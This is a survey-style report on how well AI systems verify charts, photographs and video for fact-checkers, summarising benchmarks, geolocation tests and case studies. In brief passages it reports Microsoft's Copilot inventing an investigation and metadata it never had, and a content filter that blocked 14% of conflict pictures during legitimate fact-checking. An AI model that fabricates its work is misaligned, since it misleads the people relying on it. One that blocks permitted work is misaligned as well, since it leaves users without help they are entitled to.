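Researchers first tested whether software could check written claims against charts. Akhtar, Cocarascu and Simperl (2023), in *Reading and Reasoning over Chart Images for Evidence-based Automated Fact-Checking*, built the ChartFC dataset from TabFact, the collection of statements about Wikipedia tables. Their program matched the words of each statement to the table's columns and kept cases that needed no more than two columns and 20 rows. It then drew those columns as a bar chart, varying the colours, background and direction of the bars. This produced 15,886 claim-chart pairs. In a hand check of 100 pairs, 92 claims could be settled from their charts.

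In one test, models had to decide whether a chart supported or refuted a claim. The researchers' own system, ChartBERT, read the text in the chart image and passed it, along with its position, to a language model. It was right 63.8% of the time, and the best of 75 other combinations of image and language software reached 62.7%. Answering "supports" every time would have scored about 56%, so these systems had learned little about reading charts.

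ChartCheck, from later in 2023, used real charts. Akhtar and colleagues took bar, line, area and pie charts and scatterplots from Wikimedia Commons, the image library behind Wikipedia, and paid online workers to discard unreadable ones. Other workers wrote claims that each chart supported or refuted, with explanations, and a third group corrected them. ChartCheck contains 10,480 claims about 1,683 charts.

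The best system converted the chart into a table, then judged the claim against the table, and scored 73.8%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model that accepted images, scored 72.9% without being given examples. People scored 95.7%. Students who read 100 of GPT-4V's explanations found that about half were completely wrong or had major errors; one explanation described 45% as "more than half".

These scores are now out of date. But both datasets, like FEVER, count misleading evidence as correct, and better models don't remove that limit.

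### Reading charts in 2026

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text, have improved greatly since then. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, adapted a test of how well the public reads charts. They drew 12 new graphics that models could not have seen in training and asked 53 questions 120 times each. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.7% correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. Claude's score is too low because it often explained its choice, and the marking program then counted the answer as wrong.

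Each model either clearly beat the public's score or got a perfect score on at least 40 of the 53 questions. The comparison is approximate because the public's answers came from the original test, which used different charts. The models also had some odd failures that the averages don't show. The public read a value from a scatterplot correctly 85% of the time, but no model exceeded 33%. On a map shaded by value, GPT-5.2 Pro read a region's approximate value correctly every time but almost always failed to compare regions. Gemini 3 Flash compared regions correctly every time but read the value correctly in only 40% of trials. A fact-checker therefore can't assume that a model that answers one question correctly will get the next one right.

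### Spotting misleading charts

Models are worse at identifying what is wrong with a chart than at detecting that it is misleading. Tonglet and colleagues gave several models definitions of the 12 faults and asked which applied to each chart. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, both from 2025, distinguished misleading charts from sound ones about 84% of the time. But GPT-4.1 identified exactly the right faults in only 54% of the misleading charts, and o3 in 59%. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 also flagged roughly four in ten of the sound charts as misleading, and o3 about three in ten.

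Newer models raised false alarms too. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) introduced a benchmark of more than 3,000 questions about misleading charts. Seto and colleagues reused its charts and corrected 285 of them by removing the fault. On these corrected charts, Claude Opus 4.5 reported 250 faults, GPT-5.2 Pro 418 and Gemini 3 Flash 625. Across the three models, the most common reported fault was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of taste.

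People also disagree about which faults a chart has. Tonglet and colleagues hired annotators with doctorates, who reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.53).

A model that cannot name a chart's fault may still avoid being fooled by it, so Mahbub and colleagues tested whether misleading charts change models' answers. They drew 800 pairs of charts, each with one sound and one misleading chart of the same data, and asked the same question about both. The seven possible answers were in order, for instance from a strong decrease to a strong increase. If the right answer is the third, and a model picks the fourth for the sound chart and the sixth for the misleading one, the misleading design has added two steps of error. Averaged over all pairs, misleading designs added 0.50 steps for GPT-4o and 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Upside-down axes added the most error, almost two steps for GPT-4o.

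Asking models to write out a chart's axes and values before answering halved GPT-4o's added error and cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.02. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse, partly because it misread some values and then reasoned from them.

The most recent of these tests, by Li and colleagues, had models act on what they saw. It used 140 pairs of web tasks, and only the chart differed within a pair. In each task, an agent opened a page with a chart and then chose an option on a form, such as which region should get priority. One option followed from the data, another from the misleading impression, and the last was irrelevant. The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly for the strongest model from each of three companies and for all 13 models tested.

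| Model | Sound chart | Misleading chart | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 48.6% | 45.7% |
| Average of 13 models | 77.4% | 43.2% | 39.6% |

When an agent succeeded with the sound chart but failed with the misleading one, it chose the option that matched the false impression 89% of the time. A general warning about misleading charts raised six models' average score only from 40.8% to 45.6%. The agents were doing office tasks, and a system told to check charts against their sources might do better. But an agent that comes across a chart while researching something else is in much the same position as these agents.

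### Recovering the data

If nobody has published the data behind a chart, a fact-checker can estimate the values from the image. In WebPlotDigitizer, a common tool for this, the user marks known points on the axes and then clicks on each bar or dot. The tool uses the marked points to convert each click's pixel position into a value. If 48 is at pixel 400 and 52 is at pixel 200, each pixel is worth 0.02, so a bar that ends at pixel 300 stands for 50. A click that misses by five pixels changes the answer by 0.1.

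For *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who regularly extract data from charts in finance, science and social science. All of them relied on data-extraction tools and found them tedious. Most had tried language models but couldn't tell which values were wrong. In the researchers' tests on charts without printed values, current models usually got the rows and columns right but the numbers wrong. Training a small model first to read positions on an axis and then to read whole charts made its numbers much more accurate.

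*Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) describes a method that has a model read the same chart several times, then takes the median value for each cell of the extracted table. On crowded charts of World Bank data, this improved accuracy by up to 23% relative to one reading. A fact-checker can also use the spread between readings to decide which cells to check by hand, although the spread won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

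No method can recover raw measurements that a chart doesn't show. A bar that shows an average, for example, doesn't show the individual results behind it. *SciChartAlign* (2026), a dataset for training models on scientific charts, therefore counts an extraction as successful if it matches the visible pattern.

### Grade

A system can read a chart, estimate its data and list possible faults, but a person needs to check the results. Plotting the estimated values over the original chart takes a minute or two and exposes most misreadings. The person should treat the listed faults as suggestions, because models often report faults in sound charts.

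Given the original table and the correct axis values, a program can calculate on its own how much a bar chart exaggerates a difference. A person must decide what message ordinary readers would take from the graphic, and whether a design choice that breaks a rule misleads them.

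## Verifying photographs

A photograph has no underlying data table to check it against, as a chart does, so fact-checkers reconstruct its history, from when it was taken to the post that now makes a claim about it. Often the photograph is genuine and only the text beside it is false.

### Five questions

Journalists usually ask five questions about a picture: whether it is the original or someone has used it before, who took it, when, where, and why. *Image, Tell me your story!* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) takes these questions from a 2020 guide by Urbani. Fact-checkers treat the question about earlier use as the most important, because an earlier copy often answers the others.

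One post presented a photograph as a scene from the civil war in northern Ethiopia. Fact-checkers found the same picture on the verified Twitter account of the Ethiopian publication Addis Standard, dated 16 August 2019, with a caption about American soldiers. The war began in November 2020, so the date alone refuted the claim. A good correction also needs to explain what the photograph shows, in this case a joint exercise by US and Ethiopian troops at the Hurso training centre.

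The person spreading a picture is seldom the one who took it, so fact-checkers look for the photographer. They check social media profiles and interview the people involved, which also helps them judge how far to trust the original caption. Naming the photographer can put that person at risk, so the name does not always belong in the published report.

The photographer's reason for taking a picture also differs from the claimant's reason for sharing it. Most photographers want to report an event, but some are activists with an agenda. A fake image may begin as an artist's harmless work that someone else passes off as news.

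### Searching with the picture

A reverse image search engine reduces a picture to a fingerprint of its colours, shapes, textures and patterns, then looks for similar fingerprints in its database (*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, *Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025). Each engine has its own database, so fact-checkers who find nothing on Google try Yandex, Bing or TinEye. They may also search with only part of the picture, such as a distinctive building, or flip the picture in case someone has mirrored it.

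Searching with only one reverse image search engine misses many earlier copies of a picture. Tonglet and colleagues ran Google's service on pictures for which fact-checkers had already found earlier copies, and it returned a usable page for only 66.2% of them. Part of the shortfall arose because their software could not open most social media posts, which a fact-checker can read in an ordinary browser.

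The fact-checker then looks for the oldest copy. One widely shared photograph supposedly showed an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021, but fact-checkers established that it showed an American plane in the Philippines in 2013. An old copy settles a case like this because a picture cannot show an event that happened after its publication. Failing to find a copy from before an event doesn't prove that the photograph shows that event, because an older copy may exist that search engines haven't indexed.

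The date on a web page can also mislead, because editors sometimes add a new picture to an old article. An archived version of the page from that date shows whether the picture was there. The oldest copies of a picture also tend to be larger and less cropped, and may still carry the photographer's credit.

Cameras and phones store the date and time, and often the coordinates, in the image file as EXIF metadata. Most social media platforms remove this metadata when someone uploads a picture, and screenshots don't preserve it, so fact-checkers ask the photographer for the original file. Even then, the camera's clock may have been wrong or somebody may have edited the metadata.

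If no reverse image search engine finds a copy of a photograph, fact-checkers search for a description of the scene instead. They may find a reliably captioned picture of the same event that another photographer took from a few metres away.

### Working out the place and the time

Geolocation means using what a picture shows to work out where it was taken. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu does it. Casapu is the world champion at GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of street-level photographs. In one picture of a road, he took a red hipped roof and white walls as signs of Spain or Portugal. The trees resembled eucalyptus, which suggested northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia. Casapu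 checks roads and electricity poles first because they are often the same throughout a country, then vegetation and architecture.

Naming a region such as Galicia is a good answer in a geography game, but a fact-checker may need to know which village a photograph shows, or which side of a border. Written signs help most, since a shop name or a telephone code can lead to the exact street. Fact-checkers can also search map data for a combination of features. The German broadcaster DW tested Spot, a tool that turns a description in ordinary language into a search of OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. The user can then open each match in Google Street View.

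The last step is to compare the picture with a map or satellite image of the candidate place. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) describes a picture of a canal bridge in which the road network matched the one below the Sart Canal Bridge. The Ringvaart aqueduct was another possible match, but it crosses a four-lane highway that the picture does not show. One clear mismatch like this rules a place out, unless someone has rebuilt it since the picture was taken. Confirming a place takes several matches, preferably of unrelated things such as a road junction, a row of windows and the line of hills behind them.

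Shadows give a rough check on the date and time. If a two-metre post casts a two-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, and at any given moment it is at that height only along one circle on the Earth's surface. In Stockholm on 21 December, the sun rises no higher than about 7 degrees, so the same post's shadow would be at least 15 metres long. A picture with short shadows cannot have been taken there on that day. If the place and date are known, the length and direction of a shadow give the approximate hour. Weather records provide a similar check, because a dry street is hard to reconcile with a day of continuous rain.

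### False captions and altered pictures

Enlarging an authentic picture, or running software that looks for signs of editing, won't reveal that its caption is false. The evidence has to come from outside the picture, and a single firm fact about when or where it was taken may be enough, as with the Ethiopian soldiers.

To show exactly what somebody added to or removed from a picture, a fact-checker compares it with the unaltered original. Without the original, an odd edge or a strange hand is only a ground for suspicion, since poor compression can produce both. The date of the altered copy is weak evidence of when the photograph was taken, because the editing may have happened years later. Once fact-checkers have the original, they still have to answer the five questions about it.

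Software often fails to find that original. Tonglet and colleagues' system picked the oldest copy among the search results, but the results seldom included the unaltered picture. When they supplied the originals that fact-checkers had identified, GPT-4's score for naming the source rose from 6.3 to 9.3 out of 100, a large relative gain from a very low starting score.

An entirely fabricated picture has no original for a fact-checker to find. Watermarks and AI detectors may help, and the fact-checker can also look for something in the scene that could not have existed at the claimed time.

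### Caulfield's overnight run

Until recently, chatbots were bad at verifying photographs. In August 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven of them ten photographs by photojournalists. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the correct place, date and photographer, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did best and was fully right just over a quarter of the time.

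Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and then searched for those words. One mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one damaged by shelling in Ukraine, since a partly collapsed ceiling fits both. Grok identified a flood in Valencia as one in Venice because someone in the picture wore a shirt that read "Venice Beach". Microsoft's Copilot made up an entire investigation, including metadata for a screenshot that had none.

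Mike Caulfield, who researches how people judge online information, told CJR at the time that a model's reasoning was very often "just a first draft". By November 2026 his view of automated checking had changed a lot. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes a fact-checking agent that he built over about a month and tuned on a couple of hundred examples. He ran it overnight on 82 new pictures from the social network X.

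One post said that the American wrestler and actor John Cena had gone out in a red floral dress. The agent traced the picture to a photograph by the agency Backgrid that the Australian news site PerthNow had published on 11 February 2023. It shows Cena on the Melbourne set of the film *Ricky Stanicky* in a black T-shirt, a checked miniskirt, stockings and lace-up boots. To show that the post's picture was made from this photograph, the agent pointed to details that someone changing the clothes had no reason to touch. The truck's taillight, the white car and the diagonal pattern on the wall line up, and in both versions Cena holds the same paper and looks to his left.

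The Cena picture was altered and also had a false caption. A fact-checker who stopped after finding the set photographs might have called the post a genuine film still with a misleading caption, and missed that the dress had been added.

Another post claimed to show the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent identified PlayStation 2 copies in the children's hands and Xbox copies on the shelf behind them. It found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would reach North American shops on 7 June 2005. It also found a report of a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. Caulfield thinks even an experienced fact-checker would have had trouble finding the Xbox release date.

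A fake picture can also show something true. Caulfield ran a separate watermark check on a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened and found that it had been made or edited with AI. The finished report still cited an auction house's photograph of Kennedy wearing such a brace. It described the post's other claim, that the brace caused his death, as one that medical reviewers dispute.

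These examples are impressive, and readers can follow the links to check them, but Caulfield chose which ones to publish. He alone judged the 82 results, and he gave no count of errors. Many of the pictures were old ones, or variations on pictures that fact-checkers had already dealt with, in some cases ten years earlier. Caulfield expects every fact-checker to be supervising a process like his by the middle of 2027, but he still says its output "requires human validation".

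### 5Pils and its successors

Models appear less capable in tests with answer keys, although the models tested are older. Tonglet and colleagues built the first large test of this kind, 5Pils, from 1,676 pictures that Factly in India, PesaCheck in Kenya and 211Check in South Sudan had checked between 2019 and 2023. GPT-4 extracted the answers to the five questions from the published articles. Three students reviewed the answers for 50 pictures and, by majority vote, judged at least 94% correct for each question. The fact-checkers mentioned reverse image search in 86% of the articles and geolocation in about 2%.

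For each picture, a system could use up to three web pages found by Google's reverse image search. The researchers removed other organisations' fact-checks and anything newer than the article. A correct date earned full marks, a date one year off earned half, and a date three years off earned a quarter. The small open model Llava scored best on dates, with 39%. For places, an error of 1,000 kilometres earned half marks, and the best score was about 50%. GPT-4 gave the exact date for 7.6% of pictures and at least the right year for 19.8%.

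The researchers then read GPT-4's answers for 100 pictures. About 32% were wholly or partly correct, and in another 20% the model correctly answered that it did not have enough information. In 18% it relied on irrelevant web pages. OpenAI's content filter blocked 14%, mainly for pictures of conflict and violence, which are a large part of what fact-checkers examine.

*COVE* (2025) checks a photo caption in two steps. The system predicts the picture's true context, then decides whether the caption fits it. If part of the context is missing, it generates a question and looks for the answer in Wikipedia. For example, once it has recognised an event, it may be able to find the date.

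Geng and colleagues extended the work to 4,982 pictures from 22 organisations in 17 countries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, had the best scores for both date (30%) and place (45%). No model scored above 8 out of 100 for naming the source, partly because the scoring compares wording. Tonglet and colleagues had noticed that a model could lose marks for naming the photographer when the fact-checkers had named only a website.

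Their dataset also tests how well models compare photographs with maps, using 195 outdoor pictures. Each picture comes with one correct location and two wrong ones, and the model has to say whether a given location fits. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, scored 81 out of 100 when it received the place's name, 74 with a map and 68 with a satellite image. It apparently recognised many places but had difficulty matching a view from the ground to one from above, as fact-checkers do to confirm a location.

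Knowing a picture's history makes it much easier to judge claims about it. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, scored 72 out of 100 when given only the picture and the claim. Its score rose to 89 when it also had the fact-checkers' account of the picture's context, but only to 74 when it used context it had worked out itself.

The systems in these tests mostly searched with the picture and read the pages they found. *NewsRECON* (2026) instead retrieves news articles that may describe the event, which earlier methods had not used to find a picture's date and place. Some of those methods also chose from a short list of dates and places, which fact-checkers don't have.

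### RW-Post and EviScene

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether systems can both find the evidence and reach the verdict. To build *RW-Post*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) began with 13,000 Snopes articles and kept those in which a picture mattered to the claim. They recovered the original social media posts and used GPT-4o to extract the evidence that Snopes had cited. The main test has 1,268 posts, which a system must judge true, false or unproven.

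Given only the text, GPT-4o mini judged 30.6% of posts correctly, no better than guessing among three verdicts, and it recognised only 7.5% of the false claims. Adding the picture raised its accuracy to 34.5%. With Snopes's evidence it reached 84.5%, and adding the picture to that evidence made no real difference, perhaps partly because the written evidence already describes what the picture shows. In *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, annotators judged the picture unnecessary for 80 of 112 claims on which adding it had changed GPT-4o's verdict, for better or worse.

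Accuracy fell when the system had to search for evidence itself. Xu and colleagues' system, AgentFact, runs on GPT-4o mini and divides the work into planning, web search, reverse image search, reasoning and explanation. It was right 57.8% of the time, while two rival systems scored 46.5% and 42.1%. The researchers blocked major fact-checking websites and anything published on or after the date of the Snopes article. AgentFact scored 27 points lower than the same model given Snopes's evidence, mostly because it didn't find what the fact-checkers had found.

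Some of AgentFact's correct verdicts had poor support. One post claimed to show 26 corrupt politicians in China shortly before their execution. Snopes found the photograph's original caption in the archive of the picture agency Getty Images. According to the caption, the photograph showed a sentencing rally for convicted criminals in Wenzhou in 2004. AgentFact also called the claim false, but an editor could not have published its explanation, which relied on a Getty search page of stock photographs of death row inmates and general background on China's anti-corruption campaign.

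In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, EviLens, has 10,174 pictures. Some come from the web, and the researchers generated the others, either with a deliberate error or from documented facts. The errors are of 12 types, such as an event that never took place, a wrong detail or a false setting. Two experts reviewed every picture, and a third settled disagreements. The system receives only the picture and an instruction to check it, so it has to identify the claim to check.

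EviScene is an agent that can take up to 24 actions to check a picture. It can inspect parts of the picture, search the web with words or images, read pages and compare the picture with others. It was again barred from using fact-checking websites. The table shows the results on 1,527 test pictures. Accuracy is the average of the scores on true pictures and on false pictures, and "sound evidence" is the share of all pictures for which the verdict was right and the stated grounds were sufficient.

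| Model | Accuracy, picture only | Accuracy, as agent | Sound evidence, picture only | Sound evidence, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | not reported | 79.1% | not reported | 52.3% |

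All these models date from 2026. Searching raised accuracy by a few points for most of them and greatly improved their evidence, though a model that sees only the picture has little to cite. The trained version of Qwen3.5-9B learned from 4,872 investigations by a much larger model, then from corrections to its own investigations. It gave the best-supported answers, but about a third of its correct verdicts lacked sufficient grounds. Its sound-evidence score fell to 35.9% without web search and to 40.0% without image search.

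An average score can hide a strong bias towards calling pictures false. Run as an agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 95% of the false pictures but accepted only 30% of the true ones, so a fact-checker who relied on it would wrongly doubt most genuine pictures. The grading also has a weakness, because Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers, including its own, and had helped to train the winning system.

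### Models as geolocators

Models have improved fastest at geolocation. Bellingcat, an organisation that investigates conflicts and crimes with publicly available material, tested chatbots on its staff's holiday photographs in June 2025 and again two months later. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode did best and was the only one to place a beach hotel and Ferris wheel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. GPT-5 did worse than an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, and put the same beach in France.

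A year later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a much larger test. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models estimated where 6,000 photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr were taken, without searching the web or using any other tool. The table compares the models with the best GeoGuessr players in earlier research.

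| Model or group | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division | 151 km | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic concluded that the best models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" for outdoor photographs. The human players had a different task. They saw Street View scenes and could look around and move, which should have made it easier. But Flickr pictures are more varied than Street View's pictures of roads, and nobody tested people on the same photographs.

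In October 2026, Bellingcat tested Anthropic's claim. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, found big improvements but concluded that humans remain key. Anthropic's own test helps explain both findings. A median error of 37 kilometres is remarkable for a model that sees only one picture, and the model usually identifies the right region. But a fact-checker may need to know which street a building stood on, and even the best model was more than a kilometre out for three-quarters of the pictures.

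A model's guess about where a photograph was taken is still useful, because it narrows the area that someone has to search. An agent with access to maps could continue the search, and its answer would be easy to check if it listed the features it had matched. A confident place name without that list is much less useful, because the fact-checker would have to redo the geolocation.

### Grade

An automated system can search for earlier copies of a photograph, compare versions and suggest a place and date, provided a person checks the results. The check takes about a minute when the system shows the photograph beside the earlier copy and links to the older page. The person should open that page to confirm its date and caption, because even the best agents often reach the right verdict on weak evidence. A photograph may still be old if the system finds no earlier copy.

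A person must contact the photographer, ask for the original file and decide whether it is safe to publish a name. A person is also needed when people dispute why a photographer took a picture and the photographer has never explained it.

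## Verifying video and audio recordings

Sometimes fact-checkers use a recording as evidence and have to search hours of debates or interviews for what somebody said. At other times the claim is about the recording itself, usually a short clip on social media, and they have to find out whether the post describes it accurately. Checking a clip resembles checking a photograph, except that an editor can also change a clip's meaning by starting it late or stopping it early.

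### Finding what somebody said

Hrckova and colleagues' interviewees in Central Europe often searched parliamentary speeches and recorded interviews to check whether a person had said what others accused them of saying. They frequently had to watch hours of video, many times without result, and most wanted searchable transcripts in local languages.

Fact-checkers can hardly avoid watching some recordings that don't help, because one recording is enough to confirm a quotation, but showing that a politician never said something would require every recording in which they might have said it. To narrow the search, fact-checkers first try to learn from whoever is spreading the quotation when and where the politician supposedly said it. If they still find nothing, they can report that they found no record of the quotation, which is a weaker claim than saying that the politician never said it.

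Many parliaments publish transcripts, but these are edited. Hansard, the official report of the British Parliament, leaves out repetitions and corrects obvious mistakes. Members of the US Congress can revise their remarks for the Congressional Record and add speeches they never delivered. A transcript helps locate a passage, but the recording is the primary source. In the online archive of the American broadcaster C-SPAN, users can search captions and go straight to the matching point in the video.

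The fact-checker then listens to the passage and several minutes on either side to learn who is speaking and whether they are quoting someone else. For example, a search for "pensions are a waste of money" would find a minister saying "My opponents think pensions are a waste of money", even though the minister is describing someone else's view. If the quotation is a translation, someone who knows the language needs to hear the original.

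### Speech recognition across languages and accents

Speech recognition software can supply a transcript where no official one exists, but few fact-checkers used it in early 2022. For *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers*, Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues (2022) asked 17 journalists and fact-checkers, most of them Nordic, which tools they used. Two named the transcription service Amberscript, and one named oTranscribe, which helps people type transcripts by hand. The respondents also wanted tools that could monitor political debates on radio and television.

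By mid-2024, the complaint was about how well the tools worked. Five of the ten professionals Warren and colleagues interviewed said that many tools were less reliable for languages other than English or for non-Western accents. A Nigerian journalist said most AI tools "do not understand African accents", including his own. An Argentine fact-checker, by contrast, praised TranscribeMe, which Argentinians had adapted for local use. A respondent to Hrckova and colleagues' survey also had trouble with dialect.

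Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A speaker at 150 words a minute says 9,000 words in an hour, so a rate of 5% means about 450 errors. That is accurate enough for finding a topic but not for quoting, because leaving out "not" counts as only one error but can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

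Speech recognition has since expanded to many more languages. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a set of open models for more than 1,600 languages, and reported a character error rate below 10% for 78% of them. This rate counts wrong letters, and the share of wrong words is usually higher. If one letter in ten is wrong and the errors fall at random, about 40% of five-letter words contain a mistake. Many of these languages had no speech recognition before, and even a rough transcript may help a fact-checker decide which ten minutes of a meeting to hear. The average error rate for a language is a poor guide to accuracy on a particular accent, or on a debate in which people interrupt each other. A fact-checker can test a tool by correcting five minutes of its output by hand.

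Speech recognition models can also invent text. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that about 1% of their transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper contained phrases or sentences nobody had spoken. Long pauses made this more likely. Software can reduce the risk by first finding the parts of a recording that contain speech. Açıl (2026) did this in *Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* when transcribing Turkish clips with a 2023 version of Whisper, and marked silent clips "no speech".

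### Asking questions about long recordings

Once a transcript exists, a language model can search it by meaning as well as by exact words. Current models can read the whole transcript of an hour of speech at once. Questions about what happened on screen are harder, since the model has to process the pictures too.

Video-MME, a 2024 benchmark, tests models with multiple-choice questions about videos that last from a few seconds to an hour. Google reported in May 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 84.8% correctly, and newer models probably do better. But the options in a multiple-choice question always include the right answer. A fact-checker who asks when a minister mentioned a contract needs the exact minute, or needs to be told that the minister never mentioned it. The fact-checker can check a time stamp in seconds, but has to go through the recording again to confirm that the subject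 never came up.

### Tracing a clip through its still frames

Fact-checkers start with a reverse image search when they don't know where a clip came from. Image search engines don't accept whole videos, so the fact-checker needs still frames. The InVID-WeVerify plugin, a free browser extension that grew out of two European research projects, automatically extracts representative frames, called keyframes, from a linked or uploaded video. The user can then send these frames to several search engines.

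Hrckova and colleagues' interviewees found the plugin very useful but said complex cases needed more than a search with video frames. Five of the 17 people in Dierickx and colleagues' study named the plugin, while seven named TinEye.

In a reverse image search, a sharp frame with a shop sign or an unusual building is much more likely to produce a match than a blurred frame of a crowd. Searching for a frame from each shot often helps, because an editor may have joined footage from different places and only one piece may have an older copy online.

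Searching for a video's source with frames from the video often misses it. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, tested this on videos they had edited themselves, so they knew the originals. They searched Google Lens with 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip and checked the first ten results for each frame, which found 26% of the originals. Searching with words that a model wrote after viewing the clip found up to 60%, and needed no more than six candidate videos. A likely reason is that search engines index a video's title and preview picture more thoroughly than the frames inside it. Fact-checkers should therefore also search in words, including any visible text and an exact phrase from the soundtrack.

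Fact-checkers look for the longest and earliest version of a recording. They may be able to identify the event from a broadcaster's logo or the design of a lectern, and the organiser or broadcaster may have published a full recording. As with a photograph, a copy older than the supposed event proves that the claimed date is false.

### Cuts, speed and sound

A fact-checker who has the full recording can play it alongside the clip and note what is missing. Without it, the clip may still show signs of a cut, such as the speaker's head jumping between two frames or the background noise stopping abruptly. Editors can hide a cut by briefly showing the audience while the sound continues. A visible cut doesn't prove deception, since most news reports contain dozens.

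Changes in speed affect sound as well as movement. If an editor slows a recording to 75% of its normal speed, 60 seconds of footage last 80 seconds, and a voice at 200 hertz drops to 150. A video that spread in May 2019 made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem to slur her words. *The Washington Post* compared it with the original and found that somebody had slowed it to about 75%. The editor had apparently also raised the pitch of her voice to hide the change, so a fact-checker who relied on pitch alone could have missed it.

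Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Fast and Slow*, used the link between speed and pitch to train a detector of speed changes in video. Software found places where the pitch shifted, which provided more than 8,000 examples without hand labelling. The detector learned to recognise speed changes from the pictures alone, so it also works on clips with music added. It was right 92% of the time.

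But it looks for the moment when the speed changes, and the Pelosi video was slow throughout. Detecting that requires estimating absolute speed, which is much harder. On test videos that included extreme slow motion, Wu and colleagues' model was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9 and human experts by about 1.6. A general video language model was wrong by a factor of almost five. Slowing a clip to 75% changes its speed by a factor of only 1.33, which is smaller than any of these errors, so comparison with the original remains the reliable method.

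Sound and picture can also come from different recordings. A speaker's lips should close on every "p", "b" and "m". Sound travels about a kilometre in three seconds, so if the sight and sound of a distant explosion coincide, someone has probably added or shifted the sound. A cloned voice needs other tests, but a mismatch with the lips is suspicious there too.

Video is easier to date than a photograph because it shows movement. Smoke and flags show the wind direction, which a fact-checker can compare with weather records. The sun moves about 15 degrees an hour across the sky, so if shadows point in clearly different directions in two shots of the same street, hours passed between them, even if the uploader claims it was minutes.

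### A clip that stopped too soon

On 7 March 2020 Joe Biden, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, spoke at a rally in Kansas City, Missouri. Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, soon posted a clip in which Biden said, "we can only re-elect Donald Trump," and Trump shared it.

The source was easy to trace in this case because the speaker and the occasion were obvious, news organisations had filmed the rally, and fact-checkers could use the words in the clip to find the right point in the speech. The full recording showed that Biden had stumbled, excused himself and said that Democrats could only re-elect Trump "if in fact we get engaged in this circular firing squad". The clip ended just before the "if", so it left out his warning to his party against attacking its own candidates.

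Fact-checkers working with Facebook rated the clip partly false. Twitter labelled it "manipulated media", the first time it had used that label. Scavino answered that the video was not manipulated. He was right in the narrow sense that Biden did say those words, in that order, in continuous footage. Software that looks for signs of tampering would have found none, because the evidence that the clip was misleading was in the seconds after it ended. The false part was the impression that Biden had endorsed his opponent, and a useful verdict has to separate that impression from the words.

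### What video benchmarks show

Automated systems mostly do not watch a clip as a person would. Açıl's Turkish system has a vision-language model describe eight frames in a paragraph, adds a transcript of the speech, and works only from those two texts. One test claim gave a false location for real footage of a sandbank. The description mentioned the wave patterns and tourists but did not identify the location.

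Açıl took most of the data from the Turkish organisation Teyit. Only 124 of the 1,151 claims from Teyit were true, so a system that called them all false would be right 89% of the time. *A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation* (2025) presents another dataset, which uses videos from Snopes and labels six kinds of fakery, including edits to the timing. A system must show where the problem lies as well as give a verdict.

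Systems depend heavily on evidence from outside the video. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) gives the example of real flood footage with the wrong city and year. The frames confirm a flood, but only an outside report can show where and when it happened. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, frame descriptions, transcripts and web search results for 195 short videos, most of them Chinese. One method, which picks a small set of evidence, scored 47 out of 100 with the web results and 27 without them. Without them, the model answered "insufficient" for 153 of the 195 videos. It judged 134 of the claims consistent with the video but could not tell whether they were true.

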